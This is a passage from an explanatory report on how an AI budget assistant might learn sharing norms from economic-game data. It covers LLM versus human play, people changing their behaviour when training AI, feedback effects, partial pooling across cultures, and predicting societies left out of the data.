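| Model | Dictator | Ultimatum proposer | Ultimatum responder | Trust game, sender | Trust game, returner |
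| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 | 37.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.8 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.8 | 11.1 | 32.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 27.1 | 18.9 |
| Centaur | 26.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 19.3 | 29.9 |

All nine proprietary models in the study, from three companies, have exactly the same score in the dictator game, probably because they all gave the same answer every time, presumably half. Many human dictators give nothing, some give half and others give an amount in between, so a single repeated answer cannot reproduce the human spread. Centaur did well in the ultimatum game but no better than the others in the dictator game, so a model whose answers vary realistically overall may not vary realistically in a particular game.

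The general-purpose models did much better when the researchers asked them to describe the whole distribution of human choices instead of playing one person at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average distance across the games fell from 21.3 to 5.4, and Claude Opus 5's from 26.7 to 8.9. These models can therefore describe a descriptive norm fairly well even though their own choices do not follow it. Testing how the budget assistant divides money could thus give quite a different impression of the norms it has absorbed than testing what it predicts people would do.

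In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), however, the trustworthiness that models expected in the trust game predicted their own reciprocity well. The paper measured these expectations by repeatedly showing models outcomes sampled from their own earlier answers until those answers settled.

Telling a model to act like a person does not give its choices a human-like spread. Ma found that a human-like identity was not enough to produce human-like choices in dictator games. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) uses a more careful method, building each simulated player from the measured traits of one real person so that the simulated group starts with a realistic mix of traits.

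Fine-tuning a language model on human choices improves its predictions about groups more than its predictions about individuals. Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on 649,394 examples from games, surveys and research papers, none of which appeared in their tests. The models' match with the distribution of human choices improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions about individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. A model can match a distribution by learning how common each choice is, without learning which person makes which choice.

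A person's earlier choices in the same game seem to be the best evidence of what she will choose next. When 20 models predicted a dictator's next gift, the lowest average error was 9.4 points out of 100 given her previous rounds in that role, and 19.4 given only her choices in other games. An assistant that starts from a group's norm and adjusts to each user may therefore need to see that user make decisions very similar to the one it will face.

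The MobLab benchmark pools players from all its countries, so even a perfect match with it would not show that a model had learned any one country's norms. If everyone in one country gave half the money and everyone in another gave nothing, a model could match the pooled data by giving half to every second recipient in both countries.

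## How norms and behaviour change over time and in response to AI

A model that learns from recorded choices can at best match a country's norms as they were when people made those choices. The choices in the 60-country spectator survey, for example, were more than seven years old when a journal published them. Some participants may have changed their minds since then, and the norms around them may have changed too. People may also choose differently because they know that an AI is learning from them. If so, even a new survey could fail to reflect current norms.

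### Learning to refuse a generous offer

Responders in rich countries often refuse a small share of the money but seldom a large one. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, tested whether people could learn to refuse both from someone else's example. In the first of two experiments, 200 participants in the United States answered 25 ultimatum offers, ranging from about 10 to about 90 cents out of a dollar, for themselves. They then answered 100 offers on behalf of another player, the Teacher, learning after each one what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they answered another 25 for themselves.

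The researchers had scripted the Teacher's preferences. Half of the participants had a Teacher who tended to refuse only low offers, and the other half had one who tended to refuse very high offers as well. An earlier version, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), reports that after the lessons the second group became 9 percentage points more likely to refuse offers of about 70 cents and 12 points more likely to refuse about 90 cents, though the money was now their own. The first group's refusals of high offers did not change significantly. Both groups became 12 to 18 points more likely to refuse low offers.

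In the second experiment, with another 200 people, the Teacher gave no feedback on the most extreme offers. Participants whose Teacher refused 70 cents still became more likely to refuse 90 cents, and the increase was 12 percentage points larger than in the other group. The Fehr–Schmidt formula explains why learning to refuse one offer might carry over to the other. Accepting 70 cents leaves the responder 40 cents ahead and scores 70 − 40β, where β is the dislike of being ahead. Refusing scores zero, so someone who refuses 70 cents must have a β above 1.75 and would also refuse 90 cents, where the cut-off is 1.125. A model in which participants estimated the Teacher's α and β fitted their choices better than models in which they learned a separate response to each offer. Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out any β of 1 or more as implausible, but some participants moved towards behaving as if they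 had one.

The journal's editors and reviewers rated the evidence "incomplete". They worried that participants with the more accepting Teacher had learned to feel less guilty about high offers, which would widen the gap between the groups without anyone learning to dislike inequality. The before-and-after figures are partial evidence against this, because refusals rose in the group with the stricter Teacher. But the experiment had no neutral Teacher, so nobody knows how much refusals would have risen after 100 rounds of thinking about fairness without a lesson. Participants also took only one test after the lessons, so it's unclear how long the change lasts.

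If the effect lasts, it matters for anyone who collects data on sharing. A worker who labels splits according to a company's guidelines is in much the same position as these participants, and her own later choices may partly reflect those guidelines.

People can also change just by playing, without a teacher. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) followed players through a repeated social dilemma, a game in which each person gains by not contributing but everyone does better if all contribute. A significant fraction of the players who at first cooperated when others did later stopped cooperating altogether, and the reverse was rare. Cooperation can also decline over years. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) tracked borrowers in Sierra Leone who shared responsibility for group loans, and traced much of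 the long-term decline in cooperation to departures from rational behaviour that varied systematically over time. An analyst who fitted separate formulas to a person's early and late rounds could therefore get two different descriptions of that person's character.

Individual choices can still be stable enough to be worth recording. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States and found that those who cooperated in one economic game tended to cooperate in others. Behaviour was about as stable over time among Americans as among Norwegians. The Swiss students' α and β were similarly stable over three months, though their taste for rewarding kindness was not.

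### Sixty years of cooperation experiments

To see whether a society has changed, researchers need to compare different people at different dates. The longest such comparison, *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022), pools 511 studies of social dilemmas from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. Cooperation rose slightly over that period, although many commentators had expected a decline. For games where players chose how much to contribute, the supplementary materials define cooperation as the share of their money they gave.

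Cooperation seems to have risen faster in China. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants, and reports a larger increase over a shorter period. Cooperation rose along with income, urbanisation, higher education and internet use.

It is hard to say what caused either trend. In a country that is getting richer and more urban, anything that rises will be correlated with wealth and city life. The American team used social conditions from five to ten years before each experiment, which makes it less likely that cooperation caused the conditions, but a shared upward trend would still produce a correlation. Experiments have also changed. If researchers gradually adopted designs that encourage cooperation, the average would rise even if people stayed the same. Most participants in the American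 studies were college students, and colleges admit a much broader group now than they did in 1956.

Americans became less confident that others would cooperate over decades in which actual cooperation rose slightly. *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China* (Liu, Spadaro and colleagues, 2026) has since examined such pessimism in both countries. A system that inferred changes in American norms from what people say about each other could therefore get the direction of change wrong.

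Behaviour in social dilemmas is also weak evidence of how people divide a fixed sum. A player who contributes more in 2017 than her grandmother did in 1956 may trust strangers more, or understand the game better, without having a different view of a fair split. The record for allocation games is short and sparse. Economists first ran the ultimatum game in 1982, so a series as long as the American social-dilemma series cannot exist before 2043.

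Only three of the small-scale societies took part in both rounds of the project. Between rounds, average dictator gifts rose by six percentage points among the Hadza and fell by six among the Tsimane, which left both at 26%. This is weak evidence that the two peoples are converging, because the procedures had changed, offers also vary between communities, and an average from about 30 people can easily be off by four points by chance. The 60-country spectator survey would be a much better baseline if someone repeated it with the same script. *The Cooperation Databank* collects decades of social-dilemma experiments in a form that computers can search, and a similar archive of dictator and ultimatum games would at least show which comparisons over time are possible.

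### Paying to teach an AI fairness

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people play the ultimatum game differently when they believe their answers will train an AI. Participants recruited online played 24 rounds as responders, with $10 to divide per round. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, half from a human partner and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. A control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The training group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but the two groups treated higher offers alike.

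Those refusals could have been an investment in the later session. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents. In the later session they would receive 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn them an extra 45 cents.

A second experiment removed that incentive for some participants. In it, 127 people trained an AI that they would face themselves, 107 trained one that only other people would face, and 101 served as controls. Both training groups refused low offers more often than the controls did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The test statistics imply a gap between trainers and controls of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, up from about 0.4 in the first experiment. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference in either experiment,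 so the prospect of training an AI changed people's behaviour, while merely bargaining with one did not.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they gain nothing from it. They also mention other explanations, including that participants hoped strangers would return the favour and that the stakes were so small that being fair cost little money. Another possible explanation is that participants felt watched, which may make people behave more fairly whether or not they are training an AI. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, and the controls did not. A control group that saw the webcam without the message about training would help separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of training an AI.

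The team's later work makes it less likely that deliberate teaching is the whole explanation. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour when they returned for another session, even after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. The researchers interpret this as habit. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, also suggests that participants may have followed their natural urge to refuse offers that seemed unfair, without thinking about future consequences.

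*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) tests that idea by having people train an AI responder instead of a proposer. Suppose Ravi is training an AI that will answer his own offers next week. If he accepts $2 now, he earns $2 and teaches the AI to accept $2, which will let him keep $8 later. Refusing costs him money both times. Participants refused unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on calculation. But a person could reach the same decision after careful thought if she believed that an AI should refuse unfair offers, even her own.

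### What the training data then record

Whatever the motive, the answers no longer measure what people ordinarily do. Suppose a responder usually accepts 25% of the money or more, but insists on at least 35% when she knows that an AI is learning from her. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, these minimums imply an α of 0.5 and about 1.17 respectively. An analyst using the second value would conclude that her dislike of being behind is more than twice as strong as her everyday choices imply. A system that used this value to predict her everyday behaviour would wrongly predict that she would refuse offers between 25% and 35%.

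This may help a developer who wants an injunctive norm, since the answers move closer to what people think others ought to do. But people do not always teach what they think is right. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. In an office, an employee who knows that the budget assistant is learning from her may teach it that projects like hers deserve more funding.

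The participants in the ultimatum experiments also didn't know how the AI would use their answers. One person might refuse $2 to teach an AI that such offers are unfair, while another might refuse it to teach a profit-seeking AI that such offers are unprofitable. The developer sees the same refusal in both cases. Telling people what the system will learn would make their answers easier to interpret, but could also change those answers again.

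### Simulated populations with AI players

Dealing with AI systems every day may also change people's norms. Two theoretical studies explore how this could happen in the ultimatum game. Their "humans" are simulated players who tend to copy whoever earns more, so the results show what could follow from that assumption, not how real people behaved.

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) presents a model in which simulated humans, without AI players, end up offering nothing and accepting anything. The paper then adds AI players that reward fairness in two ways. As responders, they are more likely to accept higher offers. As proposers, they guess the lowest offer each person would accept and offer exactly that, so people who demand more receive more.

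When AI players take part in about a tenth of interactions, the population may become fair, stay selfish, or reach a third state, depending on where it starts. In the third state, people make fair offers to AI players and accept offers from them, but refuse every offer from each other. This happens because AI proposers keep rewarding higher demands until no human offer can meet them. The third state disappears if AI responders are strict enough, for example if they accept an even split only half of the time.

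Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, separate 100 human proposers from 100 human responders and allow only two offers, 50% and 10%. AI responders that insist on 50% spread fairness much more effectively than AI proposers that always offer it, because strict responders make low offers less profitable, while generous proposers give human responders no reason to become stricter.

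The number of strict AI responders needed to bring about fair offers depends on how reliably people copy whoever earns more. If they almost always copy the higher earner, then in the model, about 58 are enough in the very long run. But with 58 strict AI responders and 100 lenient humans, a low offer still earns an average of 0.9 × 100/158, or 57% of the money, compared with 50% for a fair one. A proposer comparing the two would copy the fair strategy only about once in a thousand times. Fair offers earn more from the start only if there are more than 80 strict AI responders.

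Another kind of AI proposer offers 50% to responders who insist on it and 10% to everyone else. Only about eight are needed under the same conditions, if they always know what each responder will accept. Lenient responders earn less because these proposers offer less to people who would accept it.

In the onion game, help from a bot roughly doubled people's own sharing, which is some evidence that an artificial player can change how real people behave. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* provides evidence that a machine's influence can also outlast its use. It describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified images in a simulated medical test with help from a biased AI, and kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. Neither experiment shows that a whole community's norm would change.

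### Keeping an estimate up to date

Suppose a developer surveys 100 people and estimates that the average gift in a dictator game is 42% of the money, with a standard error of 0.02, or two percentage points. Suppose also that the true average drifts by about 0.02 a year, as likely up as down. Independent errors add as squares, so after five years the error has grown to

√(0.02² + 5 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.049

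or about five percentage points. If the norm moved steadily in one direction instead, it would be ten points away by then.

Surveying more people at the start hardly helps, because most of the error comes from drift after the survey. The table compares the developer's options if that drift is random.

| What the developer does | Error after five years |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps the estimate from 100 people | 0.049 |
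| Had surveyed 400 people at the start | 0.046 |
| Surveys 100 new people and ignores the old data | 0.020 |
| Surveys 100 new people and combines both surveys | 0.019 |

The best combination gives the old survey one seventh of the weight. If the new survey's average were 36%, the updated estimate would be about 37%.

A developer who repeats the survey every year can reduce the weight on old answers by a fixed proportion each year. With the same figures, the best long-run weights are about 62% for the latest survey, 24% for the one before and 9% for the one before that. If the norm drifted by only 0.005 a year, the latest survey should get about 22%, because older answers would be nearly as good as new ones.

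Instead of choosing these weights by hand, the developer can fit a model in which the parameter drifts over time. The model uses the surveys to estimate how fast the norm changes, and the faster it changes, the less weight old data gets. The model's uncertainty grows in years without a survey, so the budget assistant could ask the two colleagues what they think is fair when its information is too old to rely on.

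The rate of drift is hard to estimate. Two surveys of 100 people will typically differ by 0.028 through chance alone, and a true drift of 0.02 raises the typical difference only to 0.035. Separating drift from chance takes many surveys with the same questions and the same kind of sample. Partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average of all groups, can help if several groups drift at similar rates. Few allocation-game studies have been repeated over time, so any rate that a developer assumes today is mostly a guess.

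Gradual drift is also the wrong model for a sudden change, such as the one in attitudes to smoking. If a norm jumped by 20 points, a system that gave the latest survey 22% of the weight would move its estimate by only about four points in the first year. If a new survey result is far from the forecast, the developer should consider starting again with recent data.

### When the system causes the change it learns

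All of these methods assume that the norm changes independently of the AI that learns it. Suppose a company's staff would give 40% of a joint budget to whichever colleague had the weaker year. They know that the assistant is learning from them, so they teach it to give 45%. Each year they see its decisions and move a fifth of the way towards them. The company then retrains it on their new answers, which are again five points more generous than what they do in practice.

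In the first year, the assistant gives the weaker colleague 45% and the staff move to 41%. In the second, it gives 46% and the staff move to 42%. After ten years the staff are at 50%, an equal split that they would not have chosen at the start. The drift model would track and forecast this trend accurately, but the records would not show that the assistant had caused it.

Medicine has a similar problem. If doctors withdraw treatment because a system predicts that a patient will die, the death seems to confirm the prediction. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests that large data sets might allow researchers to identify decisions doctors made without any AI prediction.

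The company could test the budget assistant in the same way, by introducing it in randomly chosen offices and continuing to survey the others. If staff without the assistant stayed at 40% while the rest moved to 50%, the company would know how much of the change the assistant had caused. The comparison would become less reliable as people moved between offices and copied each other, and it would stop working once everyone had used a similar system elsewhere. The best time to record how people share without AI is therefore before such systems become common, though the record would still go out of date.

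## Fitting one model to several cultures

Even a developer with recent records from several cultures has to decide how much one culture's records should influence predictions about another. Suppose 200 people from group A gave an average of 0.47 of the money in a dictator game, and ten people from group B gave an average of 0.26. In earlier studies of many other groups, the average across groups was 0.38. How much should the developer expect the next person from group B to give?

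### Pooling, separate models and partial pooling

The simplest design fits one model to all 210 people. That model predicts a gift of 0.46 for everyone, which is close to what group A gave but far more than group B gave. Fitting a separate model to each group preserves the difference, but group B's estimate then rests on only ten people. If gifts within a group typically vary by 0.15 around its average, an average from ten people has a standard error of 0.15/√10, or about 0.05, so group B's true average could easily be 0.35.

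Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, most strongly when the group is small. The textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* gives the estimate as a weighted average of the group's own average and the overall average. For a group of n people, the weights are:

weight on the group's own average = n / (spread within groups)²

weight on the overall average = 1 / (spread between groups)²

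Suppose group averages typically differ from the overall average by 0.07. For group B, the first weight is 10/0.15², or 444, and the second is 1/0.07², or 204. The estimate is (444 × 0.26 + 204 × 0.38)/648, or about 0.30. Group A has so many people that its estimate stays very close to its own average. With these spreads, the two weights are equal for a group of about five people.

| Design | Group A | Group B | A group nobody has studied |
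| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pooled model | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| One model per group | 0.47 | 0.26 | No prediction |
| Partial pooling | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The pooled model predicts 0.46 for an unstudied group only because group A supplied most of the records.

A less obvious fault of separate models is that small groups tend to look extreme. The textbook chapter gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Among 85 Minnesota counties, the one with the highest average radon level had only two measurements. A ranking of societies by generosity has the same weakness. Rural Missouri tied for the highest average gift in the second round of experiments in small-scale societies, but Barr and colleagues had only 15 dictators there. With the invented spreads above, partial pooling would lower its estimated average from 0.47 to 0.45.

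Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can make the estimate for a particular group worse. If group B's true average is 0.26, the estimate of 0.30 is less accurate than the raw figure. This problem mostly affects people in small, unusual groups. The method also needs enough groups to estimate how much groups vary. The onion-game experiment had only two, and the difference between them is a very poor guide to that variation.

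Researchers can also pull a group's estimate towards those of similar groups instead of the overall average. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* does this by letting the estimates for countries that are close in geography or culture be correlated. This is a sensible default, but it would have failed for the Achuar and the Quichua, neighbours who made very different offers.

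### Mixtures of types

The three designs so far describe each group by its average, which may not match anyone in it. Group B's average of 0.26 could come from five people who gave half, one who gave a tenth and four who gave nothing. A mixture model assumes that the same few types exist in every group, each with its own rule, and estimates what share of each group belongs to each type. The egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians of the 60-country survey are such types.

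The analyst can partially pool the shares too. Suppose five of the ten people in group B split equally, and 70% of people do so across all groups. If the analyst gives the overall figure as much weight as ten extra people, the estimate for group B is (5 + 7)/20, or 60%.

A mixture model can predict that a proposer will probably offer either half or nothing, whereas a model of averages would predict a quarter. It also uses every group's data to learn each type's rule, so a small group's data are needed only to estimate how common each type is in that group. But the analyst has to choose the number of types, and the model will assign anyone who follows a rule it doesn't include to the closest type, even if the fit is poor. The model also needs several decisions from each person, or a comparison between randomly assigned treatments.

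### What reweighting can repair

Sometimes a sample contains the right groups in the wrong proportions. Kennedy and Gelman, in *Know your population and know your model*, recommend that psychologists correct for this with multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that political scientists use. The researcher divides the population into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree, and finds out how many people are in each. Because some cells will contain few participants, she uses partial pooling to estimate the average in each cell. She then weights these averages by the cells' true sizes.

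Suppose a company asks 80 managers and 20 other employees how much of a joint budget should go to the colleague who had the weaker year. The managers' average is 40% and the other employees' is 50%, so the raw average is 42%. If managers make up only a tenth of the company, weighting each group by its share of the company gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 50, or 49%. Oliveira and colleagues could have reweighted their Latino and White training sets in the same way to give them the same balance of men and women.

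Reweighting assumes that people who did not take part resemble the participants in their cell. That may be wrong if, say, the employees who answer surveys about fairness are the ones with a grievance. Reweighting also cannot fill in a cell that nobody sampled. In Kennedy and Gelman's example, if young and elderly people respond differently, no weighting of a sample of undergraduates can show how the elderly respond. Similarly, if the company surveyed no warehouse workers, the software may still print an estimate for them, but it would be based on other employees' answers, and the survey would contain no data to check it against.

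González Bonorino and colleagues found no field data on dictator games for several societies in their summary. A language model can produce answers for such a society, but nobody can tell whether they are right without data from real players.

Kennedy and Gelman also limit the method to estimating how new people would behave under the same experimental conditions. Reweighted results from a dictator game can be used to estimate how the whole company would play that game, but not how it would divide a budget. They doubt that the method would add much to an experiment with only about 50 people, and most of the small-scale societies had fewer than that in any one role.

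A developer doesn't always need a broader sample, though. Bulbulia argues that studies must sometimes restrict their population, since a study of elderly care should not recruit young children. If the budget assistant will serve one office, the relevant population is the people in that office.

### When the rule itself differs

Partial pooling works best when every culture follows the same rule and only the parameter values differ. Suppose instead that in country P, 80% of spectators equalise money that someone won in a lottery, but only 20% equalise money that someone earned by working faster. In country Q, 50% do so in both cases. A model with a single parameter for the dislike of inequality, fitted to equal numbers of both cases, would estimate that 50% of spectators equalise in each country. It would treat the two countries as identical, and its predictions for country P would be wrong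 by 30 percentage points in both cases. More data would make the developer more confident in these estimates without reducing the error.

The remedy is to let the penalty for inequality depend on its cause:

penalty = (a + c × luck) × gap

Here "luck" is 1 if chance produced the gap and 0 if performance did. Each country gets its own values of a and c, and c is zero in country Q. The countries' rules now differ in a parameter rather than in form, so partial pooling can handle the difference. But the developer first has to think of separating luck from performance, and the records have to include gaps produced by each. Ordinary $10 splits, where nobody has earned anything, contain no information about c.

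Partial pooling can hide a real difference even when the formula includes the right term. People in many countries give up more for a close friend than for a stranger. *Generalizability is not optional* reports this effect among participants in the United States, but no independent effect of social distance on generosity in Bangladesh and Indonesia. Its checks suggest that methodological problems alone cannot explain the result. If researchers add 20 people from a village in Bangladesh to a mostly Western data set, a model that lets only average generosity vary between groups will impose the Western effect of distance on the village. If the effect can vary too, partial pooling will still pull the village's estimate away from zero, because zero is unusual in the rest of the data.

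A mixture model can handle different rules more naturally, because each type can have its own rule, but it still needs a full list of types. A mixture of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians, for example, has no type for an Au villager who refuses a large gift because it would put her in debt.

### Predicting a society that was left out

A model that fits every society in its training data well may still fail in a new one. The best check is to remove one society's data, fit the model to the others, predict the missing society, and repeat for each society. Removing random individuals is a much easier test to pass, because their neighbours stay in the training data. In the opening example, a developer without any data from group B would predict 0.47 from group A alone and be wrong by 0.21. Predicting the average of the earlier studies, 0.38, would reduce the error to 0.12.

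Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, ran both tests on the radon data. When he removed single houses, partial pooling predicted them slightly better than the other designs, with a typical error of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the pooled model and 0.86 for separate models. When he removed whole counties, the errors in predicting their averages were 0.40 for partial pooling and 0.50 for the pooled model, while separate models could not predict them.

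Most of the gain for whole counties probably came from the soil uranium level in each county, which the partial-pooling model used and the pooled model did not. Without it, the partial-pooling model would also have had to use an overall average. For sharing norms, a similar predictor might be what people say is right, which the eight-society study by House and colleagues linked to adults' generosity. A developer entering a new society could therefore ask a few dozen people what they approve of before collecting any game data, although that link might not hold in the new society.

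*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares how well standard economic formulas and flexible machine-learning methods transfer between populations, using choices about risk. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Participants stated the certain sum they valued as much as a lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing. The best economic formula, cumulative prospect theory, has four parameters and allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. One of the flexible methods, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees and assumes no theory of choice.

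Within a single group of participants, the flexible methods were more accurate in 38 of the 44 cases, though prospect theory's average error was only 1.06 times the random forest's. The researchers then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any model achieved when fitted directly to the test group, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible. The random forest, a flexible method, often did well in a new group, but its worst failures were much worse than prospect theory's. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, its scores ranged from 1.02 to 6.42, compared with 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory.

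The random forest's main difficulty was with new questions rather than new people. One of the 14 papers had asked people in 30 countries about almost exactly the same lotteries, and the two kinds of model transferred about equally well among those countries. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with someone who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Asked about a lottery that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise, an economic formula fitted to that one answer predicts about $10.80, close to the $11 in their example. A decision tree trained only on that answer predicts $3. In the real data, the random forest did worst when every lottery in its training data had the same two prizes.

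If sharing works the same way, a flexible model could do as well as the Fehr–Schmidt formula when every society plays the same dictator game, but do much worse when the assistant moves from $10 gifts to office budgets. But structure helps only if it is correct, and ordinary $10 splits could not show whether Dev's formula or Elif's was right. Liang (2025), one of the researchers who found the advantage of economic models, says in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that researchers need more evidence on how widely it holds.

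Andrews and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new society. If a researcher has data from n societies and trains on one at a time, there is a probability of at least (n − 1)/(n + 1) that the error in a new society will be no larger than the largest error she has seen. For 15 societies, that is 14/16, or 87.5%. The guarantee assumes that the new society is drawn at random from the same population of societies as the others. Barr and colleagues chose their societies to explore diversity rather than to represent humanity, so the assumption doesn't hold for their data.

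*General Social Agents* (2025) suggests a way to make the assumption true. Researchers commit in advance to a family of settings, then draw some at random for testing. This lets them compare how well two models would predict the settings they did not draw. For norms, researchers would list every society where the assistant might work, including those that are expensive to reach, and sample from that list.

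### Deciding who belongs to a group

Testing a model on a left-out "society" requires deciding what counts as one, and Andrews and colleagues point out that this choice changes what the test measures. If each research site counts as a group, the model is tested on new sites, but some of them come from studies already in its training data. Grouping by paper instead tests the model on new papers, with new researchers and procedures as well as new people.

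Country is the easiest label to collect, but one country can include people as different as the Emory students and the rural Missourians. The label is also ambiguous for people who have moved. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* measures participants' cultural distance from the United States in two ways, by where they took part and by where they were born. A student born in Lagos who joins a study in Toronto would count as Canadian in the first analysis and Nigerian in the second.

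Letting people label themselves, as in the onion game, respects how they see their own background, but a label such as "Latino" covers people whose families come from many countries. The developer could instead ignore labels and group people by what they do. These clusters are chosen to fit the data, so a good fit is not evidence that their members share a norm. The developer would have to test them on choices she did not use to form them. Clustering would also group a frightened proposer with a fair-minded one if both offered $5. A new user has no choices on record, so the assistant could not assign her to a cluster.

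It is more practical to start with a label and let each person's choices gradually replace it. The partial-pooling formula works for this too, with choices in place of people and the group's average in place of the overall average. Suppose the 0.15 spread within group A combines a spread of 0.12 between people's usual gifts and one of 0.09 between the same person's gifts on different occasions. Before seeing any choices, the assistant predicts that a member of group A will give 0.47. If she then gives 0.20, the estimate for her drops to 0.30, because that one choice already has more weight than her group's average.

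Some norms depend on which two people are interacting. In villages in the Republic of the Congo, for example, BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers live side by side, and sharing norms govern how the two groups cooperate. If the budget assistant's two colleagues come from different groups, averaging their groups' norms may give a split that neither group would expect.

### Learning what strangers will accept

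People who deal with strangers from another group often have to learn its norms as they go. Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues (2023) studied how they do this in *Learning rules of engagement for social exchange within and between groups*, using an ultimatum game in which players divide 20 units of money.

The researchers, most of them at Leiden University, first had to create groups with different standards. They asked 210 people which offers they would accept, and varied how much money each person started with. Those who started with nothing mostly wanted about half, while those who started with 10 or 20 units accepted much less. The researchers used the answers to produce three acceptance curves, each showing how likely a group was to accept any offer from 0 to 20.

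Another 420 people then played as proposers. Before each offer, they saw a symbol or coloured figure that identified the responder's group. They knew the groups had started with different amounts, but not how much each had. In some rounds, the responders were people who would receive the money. In others, they were computers that accepted and refused offers exactly as the people did, and only the proposer earned anything.

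Over 12 or 24 offers to each group, the proposers learned to offer less to the groups that accepted less. On average, they offered people about 0.3 units more than they offered the computers. Afterwards, 364 of them estimated how likely each group was to accept each offer, with a bonus for accuracy. They thought people in the most lenient group were less likely to accept low offers than computers that behaved identically. Their estimates for the other two groups showed no clear difference between people and computers.

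Rojek-Giffin and colleagues explain this with a model of a proposer who learns by Bayesian updating but dislikes unequal splits. She scores each offer as follows, where ω is the strength of that dislike:

score = (20 − offer) × estimated chance of acceptance − ω × (offer − 10)²

Suppose a proposer offers 8 to a lenient group that always accepts. She earns 12 each time and never finds out that they would have accepted 4. If she cared only about money and had 24 rounds to play, offering 4 once as a test would be worthwhile if she saw more than a one in nine chance that the group would accept. A refusal would cost her 12 units, while an acceptance would show that she could earn 4 more in every round, or 96 in total. A proposer who dislikes unequal splits has less reason to try, because she would not enjoy keeping 16 even if the responder agreed. She can therefore update correctly on every response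 she sees and still underestimate how lenient the group is, because she never makes a low enough offer to find out.

The model with inequality aversion fitted the offers much better than a version without it, but the main comparison included only those two models. Proposers may also have started out believing that people are harder to please than machines, which would raise their first offers to people and could still affect their final estimates.

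The three groups were also not cultures, and they may not have had different norms. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder with the average α and β from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis would have different thresholds depending on how much money she started with. If she keeps her starting money when she refuses, she would insist on at least 5 of the 20 units if she started with nothing, accept 1 if she started with 10, and accept any offer if she started with 20. A researcher who found such thresholds in three real societies could easily mistake a difference in wealth for a difference in values.

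The proposers came from Western Europe and the United States, and Rojek-Giffin and colleagues caution that inequality aversion may not be universal. In cultures where proposers mind inequality less, they would probably test lower offers more often and learn the thresholds more accurately.

Like these proposers, a system trained on their records could not learn how the lenient group would respond to an offer of 4, because the records would contain many accepted offers of 8 but few offers of 4. The developer could collect the missing data by having the system make low offers to real people, but some of them would find the offers insulting. The strategy method would be a gentler way to collect it.

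## Whether a learned norm should be followed, and whose

A developer who knew exactly what each group does would still have to decide whether the assistant should do the same. The decision is hardest when it affects people from two groups at once. For example, Ingrid and Wei work on the same project. Ingrid comes from Norway, where most people would share out a lottery winner's money, and Wei comes from China, where most would let the winner keep it. Their company draws one name from each project to receive a $1,000 bonus, and this year it drew Wei's. They ask the budget assistant how to divide the money.

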